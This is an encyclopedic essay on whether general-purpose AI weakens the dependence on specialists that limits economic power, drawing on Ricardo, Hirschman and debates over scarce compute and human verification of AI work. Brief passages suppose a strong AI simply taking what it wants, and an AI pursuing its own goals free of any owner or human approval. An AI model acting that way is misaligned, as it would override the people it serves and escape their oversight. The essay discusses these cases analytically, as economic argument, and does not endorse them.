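# Whether general-purpose AI erodes the specialization that spreads economic power

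## How specialization makes everyone depend on others

The division of labour splits production into tasks that different people, firms or machines carry out. Modern economies divide labour so finely that hardly anyone makes more than a small fraction of what they use. A surgeon eats food that farmers grew, and a farmer drives a tractor that took many people to build. The rich and powerful also depend on others. A billionaire, a large company or a government can pay for a lot of work, but other people have to do it, and those people can quit, strike, raise their prices or sell to somebody else. This dependence spreads economic power and limits what any one party can do alone.

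General-purpose AI, which can do most kinds of mental work rather than a single task, might weaken that limit. Someone who owns a system that can draft contracts, design machines and keep accounts needs lawyers, engineers and accountants less. People disagree about how much less, and they argue largely from economic ideas that predate computers.

### Why people specialize

Adam Smith opened *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin factory. He wrote that a workman new to the trade could scarcely make one pin in a day and certainly not twenty. In the workshop he described, ten men divided the work into about eighteen operations, with one man drawing out the wire, another straightening it and another cutting it. Together they made some 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each, more than 240 times what the untrained man could make.

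Smith attributed the gain to practice at a single operation, the time workers save by not switching between tasks, and the machines people invent when they attend to one operation all day. Economists still teach roughly this list. A University of Connecticut (2018) lecture on factory production adds the spreading of fixed set-up costs, and contrasts the factory worker with the artisan, who needs "wide" human capital (acquired skills and knowledge) because he must master every stage.

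Learning is the largest set-up cost. A dentist must train for the same number of years whether she then fills two teeth a week or two hundred. *Specialization and Human Capital* (Rosen, 1983) bases its explanation of specialization on this fact. Because the investment in learning a skill is fixed, the return rises with use, so people do best to learn a few skills and use them heavily. Two people with identical talents would therefore still gain by training for different jobs and trading with each other.

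Becker and Murphy (1994) turned this reasoning into a model in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, first published in 1992, and asked what limits specialization. They imagine a product that requires a very large number of tasks, all of them necessary, and a team of *n* identical people who share the tasks equally. Each member covers 1/*n* of the tasks, and so has *n* times as many hours for each task as someone working alone. Members spend part of those hours getting better at the task, so output on a task rises more than in proportion to the time a worker gives it. Output per member is *A·Hᵞ·nᶿ*, where *H* is general knowledge, *A* is the level of technology, and θ is a positive number that reflects how strongly task-specific learning raises output. If θ is one half, a team four times as large produces twice as much per person.

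On those terms everyone in the market ought to join one enormous team. What prevents it, in the model, is the cost of coordinating specialists. People shirk when their own share of the output is small, they hold out for better terms when the others cannot finish without them, and they misunderstand one another. Becker and Murphy write this cost as λ*nᵝ* per member, with β larger than θ, so that it eventually outgrows the benefit. The best team size is the one at which a slightly larger team would add exactly as much cost as output:

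*n*^(β − θ) = θ*AHᵞ* / βλ

More knowledge makes the best team larger and each member narrower. Dearer coordination does the reverse.

Becker and Murphy argue, mostly from cases, that coordination costs usually limit specialization before the size of the market does. Smith had thought market size set the limit. Few paediatricians in a city specialize in a single childhood disease, although they would learn more about it that way, because parents often do not know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors. Specialists do appear where a disease demands a great deal of knowledge, as childhood cancers do. Perhaps 15 percent of physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with more than 75 percent of American physicians by the time of the paper. Becker and Murphy concede that a determined opponent could explain many such cases by market size, so the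 cases make their view plausible but do not prove it.

Workers' abilities differ partly because of inborn talent, but a surgeon is better at surgery than a welder mostly because of training. Training in one field leaves a worker ignorant of nearly everything else. A worker in a rich economy knows more than a medieval villager did, but she knows a far smaller share of the knowledge her economy uses, so she has to rely on strangers for the rest.

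### The pencil and the toaster

Even a simple product can depend on the work of many strangers. In *I, Pencil* (1958), an essay making the case for free markets, Leonard Read argued that no single person knows how to make a pencil. The cedar came from California and Oregon, the graphite from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), the clay from Mississippi and the pumice in the eraser from Italy. Producing and transporting these materials also depended on the people who supplied the saws, the ships and the loggers' coffee. Read put the total number of people involved in the millions and stressed that nobody directed them. Most had no interest in pencils and were exchanging the little they knew for things they wanted.

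The British designer Thomas Thwaites bought the cheapest toaster he could find, took it apart and tried to copy it from raw materials. In an interview carried by the public radio station WRVO (2011), he said it had about 400 parts and roughly 100 different materials. He cut the materials to five (iron, copper, nickel, mica and plastic), according to the design magazine Dezeen. He collected iron ore in Wales, and for one smelting attempt he built a furnace from hairdryers and a chimney pot, according to the catalogue of the V&A, London's museum of design. The work took nine months and cost £1,187.54, about 300 times the original toaster's price of £3.99. Thwaites was too nervous to plug his toaster into the mains, according to a review in *Make:* magazine's *Text Tool* (2011). On a desktop power supply, the elements grew hot, but not hot enough to toast bread.

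Even this was not self-sufficiency, because other people had made the hairdryers. Self-sufficiency means being able to maintain and expand production without supplies from anyone outside one's control.

### Ricardo's example

Training explains why equals trade, but not why a producer who is better at everything would trade with one who is worse. This harder case comes up repeatedly in arguments about AI. David Ricardo, an English economist, addressed it in 1817 in a chapter titled *On Foreign Trade*. He supposed that England and Portugal could both make cloth and wine, and gave the number of men each country would need, working for a year, to produce each good. Textbooks treat his figures as the labour needed to make one unit of each good.

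| Labour needed for one unit | Cloth | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 |

Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning that it can produce each with fewer resources than England can. If each country makes one unit of cloth and one of wine for itself, England uses 220 units of labour and Portugal 170. If England instead makes two units of cloth, using 200 units of labour, and Portugal makes two units of wine, using 160, they can swap one unit of cloth for one of wine. Each country then has the same goods as before, but England has saved 20 units of labour and Portugal 10.

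The saving comes from a difference in opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a producer gives up when it uses a resource. England gives up 1.2 units of cloth (120 divided by 100) to make a unit of wine, while Portugal gives up only 0.89 (80 divided by 90). Portugal therefore has a comparative advantage in wine, meaning a lower opportunity cost, and England has one in cloth. Because these are ratios, no producer can have the lower opportunity cost in both goods, however capable it is. Even if Portugal needed only a tenth as much labour for each good (9 units for cloth and 8 for wine), trading one unit of cloth for one of wine would still save England 20 units of labour and Portugal 1.

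Ricardo thought the same held between individuals. In a footnote he imagined two men who can both make shoes and hats, one of them better by a fifth at hats and by a third at shoes. For each hat he makes, the better man gives up more shoes than the other man would, so both gain if he makes only shoes and the other makes hats.

Comparative advantage guarantees that both countries in the example can gain from trade, but the price they bargain for determines how they divide the gain. Any rate between 0.89 and 1.2 units of cloth for a unit of wine makes both better off than they would be alone. At 1.15, England saves 5 units of labour on every unit of wine it buys and Portugal saves 23.5 on every unit it sells. At 0.9, England saves 30 and Portugal saves 1.

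### What the theorem assumes

Ricardo said that his result depends on people and capital staying where they are. If they could move freely, he wrote, English capitalists and the consumers of both countries would gain from making both the wine and the cloth in Portugal, and the English cloth trade would move there. He expected owners' fear of losing control of their money abroad, and people's reluctance to leave home, to prevent this. Within a single country he expected no such obstacle, so capital would quickly move from London to Yorkshire if it earned more there. The theorem therefore protects a weaker producer that has resources of its own which the stronger producer cannot absorb or redirect, because without those resources the weaker producer has nothing to trade with.

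Each side must also be free to refuse the trade. Ricardo wrote of "perfectly free commerce", and both sides are guaranteed to gain only under that condition, because a party that can refuse will not accept terms worse than not trading. Forcing a country to hand over its wine at gunpoint can leave it worse off than if it had not traded.

The stronger side must also be short of some resource. Portugal buys English cloth because its workers cannot tend vines and weave at the same time. If it had idle workers, it could weave its own cloth without making less wine. In the AI version of the argument, the scarce resource is computing power. Trading must also take less labour than it saves. When the two countries exchange cloth and wine one-for-one, they save 30 units of labour between them. If shipping the goods and finding, instructing, waiting for, checking and paying each other used up more than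 30, they would do better not to trade. Economists call these costs, apart from the shipping, transaction costs.

Finally, the two producers gain from trade only if their opportunity costs differ, and that difference can disappear. Ricardo asked what would happen if England discovered a better process for making wine. On his figures, once an English unit of wine takes about 89 units of labour, opportunity costs in the two countries are equal and neither gains from the exchange. Below that, the pattern can reverse, with England making the wine and Portugal the cloth. Portugal would lose what Ricardo called "a profitable branch of foreign trade" even though its vineyards were as good and its workers as skilled as before.

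### How trade becomes power

Portugal's loss came from a decision it had no part in, and anyone who could make that decision on purpose would have power over Portugal. The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the standard account of this kind of power in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He argued that power belongs to a relation rather than to a person, since the same man can dominate one neighbour and defer to another. Emerson's rule is that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. A builder, for example, depends heavily on a bank if he badly wants to build a house and no other bank will lend to him.

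When two parties depend on each other heavily and equally, each has a great deal of power over the other, and Emerson insisted that the two powers do not cancel out. When one party depends more, the other has an advantage, which the weaker party can reduce in four ways. It can want less of what the stronger party provides, or find other suppliers. It can also give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, for instance by conferring status, or cut off the stronger party's alternatives. Cutting off alternatives usually means joining with others in the same position, as workers do when they form a union so that the employer can no longer play one off against another.

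Emerson described whether wanting something and having alternatives raise or lower dependence, but not by how much. He thought experiments should determine exactly how the two combine. He also used "dependence" to cover nearly every form of power. Arguments about trade and AI need a narrower definition. Here, dependence is how much one party would lose if another stopped supplying it, given the alternatives available. Bargaining power is the ability to win better terms by threatening to withhold what the other side needs.

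Seventeen years before Emerson, the economist Albert Hirschman applied much the same reasoning to states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He drew on Germany's trade with the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. Germany bought a large part of Bulgaria's exports, for example, while Bulgarian goods made up only a small share of German trade. Both countries gained from the exchange, but an interruption would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany, and both governments knew it. Hirschman called the resulting leverage the influence effect. A government that wants such leverage has reason to reverse the steps on Emerson's list, by trading with partners who would struggle to find another market and paying them well enough that they stop looking for one.

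Hirschman also described a supply effect, which the economist Barry Eichengreen, in a commentary on interest.co.nz, explains as using trade to build stockpiles and steer purchases towards reliable partners, so that a country is less exposed to pressure from others. Eichengreen sees it in today's stockpiles of rare earths and in efforts to make semiconductors at home. According to the Lowy Institute's *Hirschman's warning* (2025), the American tariffs of 2025 led analysts to return to Hirschman's book. Debaere (2025) uses the book in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade and the New Geoeconomics* to teach business students how governments turn economic strength into influence abroad.

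### Gaining from trade and being hard to replace

In Ricardo's two-country world, each country depends on the other for everything it gains from trade. If Portugal refuses to sell, England goes back to spending 120 units of labour on its wine and loses the 20 it had been saving. If Spain also offers as much wine as England wants on the same terms, England loses nothing when Portugal alone refuses, because it can buy from Spain. Portugal then has no power over England, although its wine is just as good, takes just as much labour to make, and still saves England 20 units. If Portugal has nowhere else to get cloth, it still stands to lose 10 units from an English refusal, and England can push the price of wine down towards 0.89 units of cloth.

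A party can gain a great deal from trade and be very useful to its trading partners without having any power over them. It has power when it supplies something they badly want and can't easily get from anyone else.

In his essay, Read blurred the difference between an occupation and the individual worker. He wrote that neither the graphite miner nor the logger can be dispensed with, which is true of mining and logging, but the company can replace any particular miner within the week. Becker and Murphy recognized that specialists have some monopoly power where the market is so small that each is the only one of her kind, as in many rural areas. In any large city, though, several psychiatrists, copy editors or translators offer much the same skill and compete for the same clients.

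Most specialists in a large economy are therefore in Portugal's position after Spain arrives. They live far better by trading than they could alone, but almost none of them could extract much by threatening to stop. Specialization limits the power of the people at the top mainly because they depend on whole occupations. An employer who can easily replace one electrician still needs electricians, and so has to pay the going rate, keep most of them willing to work, and deal with them when they organize. This limit holds as long as nothing else can do what electricians do. If a machine could, electricians might still sell their work, and even gain by it, but threatening to withhold it would no longer give them power.

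### The question for AI

People specialize because one lifetime is too short to learn many trades. AI systems do not face that limit in the same way, since a developer can train one system in many trades and run as many copies as the hardware allows. The question is whether such a system, or whoever controls it, would still need other producers enough to give them any power over it.

Some economists, following Ricardo, argue that a general-purpose AI system would keep trading even with much weaker producers, because compute, the processing capacity it runs on, is scarce and has better uses than doing every job. Others reply that a system able to do all the work itself would not need outside specialists, because it could avoid the cost and risk of relying on anyone else. Still others expect AI systems to specialize too, for some of the same reasons people do, and so to depend on one another.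 The most pessimistic deny that both sides would be free to refuse a trade, and think a strong enough system would take what it wanted.

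## The argument that scarce compute keeps a superior AI trading

The economist Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that most people could have well-paid work, much of it similar to what they did in 2024, even if AI one day does every task better than they can. He republished the piece in 2026 with a new introduction for readers who had taken "could" to mean "will". In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (2026), Josh Hendrickson defends a similar view. Both apply Ricardo's theorem of comparative advantage to compute. People who expect AI to take every job usually argue from absolute advantage instead, reasoning that if machines do everything better, nobody will pay a person to do anything.

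### The opportunity cost of compute

Noah Smith borrows a textbook example in which a venture capitalist types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because every hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend making deals. If there were ten of him, he might not hire the secretary. An AI company can run ten copies of a system, or ten million, but every copy uses compute, which is limited at any given moment and which human brains and muscles don't need. Smith calls compute a producer-specific constraint, meaning that it limits one producer and not the other.

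In his main example, a unit of compute can handle a one-hour medical appointment and produce $1,000 of value, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so every appointment the AI takes forgoes $1,000 of value. The doctor has no comparable alternative to give up, so she should see the patient even though the AI would produce five times as much value in the appointment.

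The argument depends on the price of compute. A patient who sees the AI gets $1,000 of value minus the price of the compute, and a patient who sees the human doctor gets $200 minus her fee. If the compute costs $2,000, nobody will pay for the AI. At $900, the doctor keeps her patients only if she charges less than $100. Below $800, patients do better with the AI even if she works for free. A limit on compute therefore keeps her employed only if the other uses of compute are valuable enough to keep its price up.

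Hendrickson turns the comparison into a general rule. Let *w* be the hourly wage and *c* the price of a unit of compute. For any task *j*, let *L(j)* be what a worker produces in an hour and *A(j)* what the AI produces with a unit of compute. People do the task whenever

*w* / *L(j)* < *c* / *A(j)*

The left side is the labour cost of one unit of output, and the right side is the compute cost, which falls as *A(j)* rises if *c* is fixed. Hendrickson argues that people will still have work even if *A(j)* keeps rising for every task, because *w* and *c* will change too. Better AI makes firms want more compute and less labour, so compute becomes more expensive relative to wages until some tasks are again cheaper for people to do. Adding more AI agents does not prevent this, because they also need compute and push its price up further. He also expects a richer economy to split work into finer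 tasks and invent new products, and he thinks cheap labour would encourage firms to look for uses for it.

In this account, people keep their jobs because their wages fall relative to the price of compute. Hendrickson acknowledges that comparative advantage would be little comfort if everyone were living at subsistence.

### Reports and lessons

In a made-up example, one hour of compute can produce 1,000 reports or 100 lessons, and one hour of a person's time can produce one report or half a lesson.

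| | Reports per hour | Lessons per hour | Reports given up per lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (one compute-hour) | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Person (one hour) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The AI is a thousand times better than the person at writing reports and two hundred times better at giving lessons. But the AI gives up 10 reports for each lesson it teaches, while the person gives up only 2, so the person should teach. Each lesson she gives frees enough compute for the AI to write 10 reports, a net gain of 8. The two sides can share that gain at any exchange rate between 2 and 10 reports per lesson.

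Since a lesson takes her two hours, she earns between 1 and 5 reports an hour. Hendrickson's rule gives the same range in money. She can undercut the AI at teaching if her wage is below *c*/200, but at writing reports only if it is below *c*/1,000.

If the AI becomes ten times better at both jobs, a compute-hour yields 10,000 reports or 1,000 lessons. It still gives up 10 reports for each lesson it teaches, so the person still teaches, and there are still 8 reports to share. This is why Noah Smith tells his critics that they cannot refute the argument by assuming ever more capable AI. He is right under the theorem's assumptions. Whether those assumptions describe an economy with very capable AI depends on how scarce compute remains, whether people run out of valuable uses for it, and what else AI and people both need.

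### Whether compute stays scarce

One of Smith's readers objected that compute would get exponentially cheaper, as microchips and solar panels have, until nobody needed to ration it. Smith replied that the opportunity cost of using AI can rise even as the cost of producing it falls. Abundant AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more, which increases the value of the best uses of AI. This raises the opportunity cost of using AI for anything less valuable.

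This is a forecast about what people will want, and it does not follow from Ricardo's theorem. In the lesson example, suppose people had all the reports and lessons they wanted and some compute was still idle. Its owner would lose nothing by using it to teach. It is hard to imagine people running out of uses for compute, since they could use it for medical research, for example, for a very long time. But the human doctor loses her patients well before that, once extra engineering is worth so little that the price of compute falls below $800.

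Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (2026) gives a physical reason to expect compute to stay scarce, which is that chipmakers cannot shrink transistors forever. Gate pitches, a measure of how closely transistors sit together, are around 48 nanometres, and the smallest possible gate is about 0.34 nanometres, the width of a carbon atom. That leaves room for roughly a 140-fold improvement, less than the 280-fold fall between 2022 and 2024 in the cost of running an AI system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. This comparison is weaker evidence of scarcity than it looks, because a limit on transistor size does not limit how many chips factories make or how much work better software gets out of each one. Econlib's stronger argument is that compute also needs land, capital and electricity, and that demand has tended to grow faster than unit costs fall.

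Recent prices support Smith's distinction between cheap AI and cheap compute. On Nvidia's earnings call of 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, its finance chief and interim chief executive, said customers were renewing long leases on years-old Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. Nvidia was already shipping a much newer generation in volume. According to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), the price users pay for each unit of text a model processes was falling at the same time. One would expect chip rents to rise while AI output gets cheaper if the lower price leads people to use much more of it.

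Other figures pointed to a shortage in the autumn. Nebius, which rents out computing capacity, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). By late November the evidence was mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply in the preceding weeks. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B200 chip at $9.52 an hour in the week to 28 November, and the more powerful B300 at $10.85. The going rate is itself uncertain. For the H100, a Hopper chip, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour in mid-October, against $2.74 in an index of transactions.

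A few months of rents cannot settle how scarce compute will be when AI can do every job, but they help show how high prices would have to be for the argument to hold. Suppose the compute-hour in the example were an hour on a B200, at $9.52. The teacher could then earn at most a two-hundredth of that, or just under 5 cents an hour. For her to earn $20 an hour, the chip would have to rent for at least $4,000, about 420 times as much. The productivity figures are invented, and people earn far more than 5 cents today because AI still cannot do much of their work. But if AI became that good at everything, people would earn good wages only if compute became enormously valuable, which would take more than a mild shortage of chips. Smith predicts something like this when he imagines a society so rich that people happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

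### Competition for energy, land and capital

Human brains use no compute, but people need energy and land, and so do data centres. Noah Smith acknowledged in 2024 that this competition could break his argument, and he gives it much more prominence in his 2026 introduction. He now writes that the real economic danger is that AI takes so much land and energy that too little remains for people. Its owners might bid up the price of energy until others could not afford fuel or food. He compares the danger to the fate of horses after the motor car, and to water in the American West, where agricultural businesses take most of the Colorado River and nearby households sometimes run short.

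The lesson example shows how demanding this condition is. An hour of the person's teaching is worth at most 5 reports, which the AI could produce in 0.005 compute-hours, or 18 seconds. If the energy, land and materials that support her for each hour she works could instead build and run more than 18 seconds' worth of compute, their owner would earn more by switching. If the AI were ten times better at everything, the threshold would drop to 1.8 seconds. The size of the AI's overall advantage therefore matters a great deal when the two sides compete for the same inputs, even though it doesn't affect how they divide up tasks.

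Smith answers that energy cannot easily be turned into compute. He cites Rock's law, which says that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over the long run, so something else must be making the factories so expensive, and it is not something people use for food or heat. As long as such bottlenecks limit chip production, AI cannot use up all the resources people live on.

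The software entrepreneur Steve Newman pressed him on this point by email in March 2024, and later published the exchange as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman imagined a planetary overlord who cares only about material wealth. Feeding and housing inefficient workers would use resources that this ruler could put into more chip factories, solar panels and mining robots. Farmland could hold a solar farm instead, and a farm robot could clear ground for a factory. Employing people might make sense this year, while the supply of compute is fixed, but over a longer period the ruler would do better to build more compute. Newman did not see how Rock's law changed this, since a world economy that could no longer afford the next generation of factory could keep building the previous one, and Smith agreed.

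Smith said he didn't know whether investment would eventually go into turning energy into compute, and that it depended on technology. He stressed that a government could prevent the bad outcome with one rule, a limit on the energy that data centres use. It could also take natural resources into public ownership and pay everyone a share, as Alaska does with some of its oil income. The two men ended up agreeing that people would have plenty of work if nature or law limited the conversion of resources into AI, though Newman still expected no serious natural limit. Without a limit, they agreed, people would need a share of the wealth, and without that share many could be impoverished. Smith added that even this would happen only if AI replaced every human skill.

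Over the long run, the case for plentiful human work depends on a prediction about chip manufacturing, and on regulation if that prediction fails. Regulation would protect people in a different way from trade. A population that can cap data centres already has power over their owners through votes and laws, rather than through being useful to an AI system.

AI may already be competing with other industries for investment. Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, cites an estimate that a large AI training campus costs about $8.2 billion, and notes that such a site typically employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The average American worker is supported by about $700,000 of fixed assets, so the same money elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. He argues that the evidence so far shows data centres drawing investment away from other industries, and he too traces his reasoning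 to Ricardo. These averages do not show how many jobs the next dollar of investment would create, and a shortage of capital is far less severe than a shortage of food. But they show that compute is already competing for capital that human workers also need.

### The argument over Krier's tool

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, built a web tool that calculates how ten people and ten AI systems should divide several kinds of work to produce the most. Even when the AI systems are better at everything, and at least a thousand times better at research, the best division still gives the people work, such as making craft furniture or offering therapy, depending on the settings.

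Critics asked why there should be only ten AI systems. Companies keep adding data centres and can run more copies whenever they have the chips. Hendrickson replied that more copies bid up the price of compute. That reply works as long as the supply of chips is fixed but, as Newman pointed out, it works less well over the years it takes to build more chip factories.

Another objection was that comparative advantage determines who should do which job but not what the job pays. Roughly a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet, although each of them has a comparative advantage in something. One writer made this objection even though he defended the concept against its harsher critics. He thought comparative advantage holds in almost any circumstances, but that this hardly matters because wages can fall towards zero while it holds. Krier had already said that comparative advantage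 was not enough to ensure that people flourish and that other mechanisms would be needed too, so he and his critics were closer on this point than the tone of the argument suggested.

If only other people want the furniture and the therapy, the AI systems and their owners have no reason to trade for them. People could go on making things for one another, and might live quite well if they kept enough land and energy. But this would give them no power over the owners of AI, because the owners would lose nothing if people stopped.

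### The cost of instructing and checking

Transaction costs can use up the gain from a trade, and when an AI system hires a person, many of those costs would be in compute. In the example, the AI would use 0.01 compute-hours to give a lesson itself. To hire the teacher instead, it must give her at least 2 reports, which take 0.002 compute-hours to write. Hiring her therefore saves at most 0.008 compute-hours, or about 29 seconds of compute. If instructing her and checking her work takes longer than that, the AI does better to teach the lesson itself.

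The AI has a budget of 29 seconds to supervise two hours of the teacher's work. It could write eight reports in that time, and the budget is 80 percent of the time it would need to do the job itself. Hiring the teacher therefore saves the AI much of that time if a quick look is enough to check her work, but takes more time than it saves if the AI has to redo the work to check it, as with some legal or scientific analysis.

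Making the AI ten times faster changes nothing if it also becomes ten times faster at writing instructions and checking the results. But some of the compute tied up in dealing with people does not shrink, because people still work at human speed. The teacher still needs two hours, and if the AI has to keep any chips idle while it waits for her, the 29 seconds it can spare fall to about 3. Noah Smith is right that greater AI ability cannot by itself remove a person's comparative advantage, but it can still make her not worth hiring unless the compute needed to deal with her falls as fast as the compute needed to do her work.

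Arguments about whether powerful AI would trade with people often turn on how large this cost would be. They tend to begin with ants.

### Trading with ants

When someone suggests that a very advanced AI might trade with people, a common reply is that people don't trade with ants. Most who say this mean that ants are too weak and too stupid to offer anything worth paying for. Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI, thinks this is the wrong reason. "We don't trade with ants" lists work that ants could do for people, such as cleaning the inside of pipes and the outside of tall buildings, keeping other insects off crops, and carrying glue into cracks people can't reach.

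Her estimates are rough. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants would need 2 kilograms a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She allows $5 to draw them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants that takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass moves about 70 grams a day, which is more than she guesses is dropped in crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners cost around $35 an hour. If a person takes an hour to sweep that floor, anyone who could instruct and check the ants for less than $30 a day would save money by hiring them.

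Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. People cannot tell ants what they want or promise to pay for it, and ants may lack the concepts and memory to keep an agreement. Both sides would gain from a simple deal in which the ants leave the house at once and the owner puts a plate of honey in the garden instead of using poison, but the transaction cost of instructing an ant is close to infinite. An AI system can talk to people, so Grace concludes that comparing its relationship with people to ours with ants is misleading.

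Another writer supported her with the example of mosquitoes. People would gladly give mosquitoes stored animal blood in exchange for not being bitten, and both species would be better off. The deal can't happen because mosquitoes cannot agree to it, not because people are far more powerful.

Several readers replied that Grace had attributed too much to communication. Even if ants understood an instruction to clean a floor, they would still need to plan the job, recognize when the floor was clean enough, and adjust if somebody moved the bin, so they lack more than language. People might fail in the same way when an AI tried to explain work that depended on ideas they could not follow. Conversation with people might also be painfully slow for an AI that thinks thousands of times faster. Grace had partly anticipated this objection, pointing out that useful trades rarely need the cleverer side's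 most difficult ideas.

An AI that traded with people would also have to guard against those it couldn't trust, and some would certainly try to sabotage an AI that gave them orders. One reader imagined talking ants, one in a hundred of which took "leave or die" as an insult and devoted itself to chewing through the wiring. Guarding against those few could take more resources than the rest were worth.

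The most serious objection is that even if people can communicate and keep promises, nothing they do may be worth buying. People would stop trading even with talking, trustworthy ants once a machine could do the same jobs with fewer resources. Grace conceded much of this in the original essay. She wrote that ants can do many things people cannot, whereas AI may eventually be able to do everything people do, and then people would be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. The compute argument answers this objection only if the better machine uses a scarce input that the worker does not. In that case, a person can be worse at every task and still be worth hiring. But if a machine needs less energy and material than the person it replaces, and its owner can build as many as she likes, Newman's conclusion follows.

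Grace therefore addresses one obstacle to trade between AI and people. She shows that an AI could probably instruct people quickly, which would keep part of the 29 seconds free. She does not show that their work would be worth the other resources the trade would use, and she says that at some point it may not be.

### Human checking as the scarce input

In practice it is mostly people who instruct AI systems and check their work, rather than the reverse, as assumed so far. This makes human time expensive in a different way. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human capacity to verify what AI produces will become the scarcest input in the economy. The cost of automating a task falls as compute and recorded knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result stays high because it depends on people's time and experience. They use these two costs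 to divide work into four zones.

| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The first widely used AI products, such as chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code, mostly belonged in the safe industrial zone, because users could judge the results in seconds. Catalini and colleagues expect longer and riskier jobs to fall increasingly into the runaway risk zone, where AI does the work for almost nothing but checking it properly is too expensive for anyone.

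The lesson example changes if a person must spend six minutes checking each lesson the AI gives. The 100 lessons from one compute-hour then need ten hours of checking, and adding compute gives no more usable lessons until more people are available to check them. A person who checks for an hour makes ten lessons usable, twenty times what she could teach in that time, and she can charge accordingly if nobody else can check them. She was previously paid only because compute was in use elsewhere, but now she is paid for something the AI cannot supply at any price. Catalini and colleagues conclude that the economy would still need people's work, contrary to an influential model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which growth eventually needs no human labour.

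The paper argues that having one AI check another is an unreliable way around this, because systems with similar training tend to share blind spots, so the second approves the first's mistakes. How serious this problem is depends on how similar the systems are and whether the answer can be tested against anything outside them. The paper's argument is much stronger for work like business plans, where a persuasive mistake might take years to show, than for code, where a program's failure to run reveals a mistake without any human judgement.

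The supply of human checkers may also shrink. People learn to judge work by doing a lot of it, usually in junior jobs, which companies automate early. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. They cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Senior experts also help train their own replacements when they turn what they know into data. Catalini and colleagues suggest remedies, including tools that condense an AI system's behaviour into something an expert can read quickly, and simulated practice for beginners who can no longer learn on the job.

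Fewer competent checkers should mean higher pay for those who remain. Whether their scarcity also gives them bargaining power depends on whether anyone insists on having the work checked. In Catalini and colleagues' own model, companies have a reason not to insist, because a company that skips the checking keeps the savings while others bear much of the harm when something goes wrong. MIT Sloan, the business school where Catalini works, describes programmers trying to review AI-written code line by line as the systems produce more than anyone can realistically read, and says the code often ships anyway.

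If a checker in that position refuses to approve the code, the company can release it anyway. She has real leverage only if courts hold the company liable for its mistakes, insurers refuse to cover unchecked work, or customers refuse to buy unchecked work. The paper therefore calls for strict liability rules and public investment in verification. But this assumes that the AI works for someone who has to answer to other people. An AI pursuing its own goals, with no owner, customers or courts to satisfy, would not need a person to approve its work.

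## The argument that a general system no longer needs other specialists

The argument from scarce compute assumes there will still be separate producers who can trade. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, challenges this by arguing that people trade because nobody can learn every useful skill, and that an AI system able to do every kind of work would not have that reason to trade. Its author expects a general AI system to coordinate its parts as a person's brain coordinates its two halves, which do different things without paying each other.

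The essay is a reply to Seb Krier, whose tool divides work between people and AI systems. Krier had written that people overrate individual intelligence, because most innovations come from organizations and markets. He thought a single "genius" model would be limited by the cost of running it and the amount of text it can take in at once, and he expected most of the value to come from products built on models. The author answers that designing a good product is a skill people learn, so a general system could learn it too. The author sees organizations and markets as how people get around the limits of a single brain, and argues that economists have mistaken them for a basic fact about intelligence. The author also questions whether future AI systems would "remain separate enough to need trade."

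That question is about AI systems trading with one another. One reader pointed out that the economists being criticized mostly expect people to trade with AI. A general system could stop needing human specialists and still need other AI systems, so the two claims have to be judged separately.

### What copying changes

The essay names five human limits that make trade worthwhile. One is that people learn slowly, so, as Rosen argued, each person does best to learn a few skills and use them heavily. A developer pays to train a model once, and every copy then has the skill. If a skill cost $10 million to teach and a million copies used it, the cost would be $10 a copy, and no copy would need to specialize to make the training worthwhile. But fixed training costs still reward developers for training a few models and using them heavily. These costs spread people across many occupations, but they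 may concentrate AI development in a few companies.

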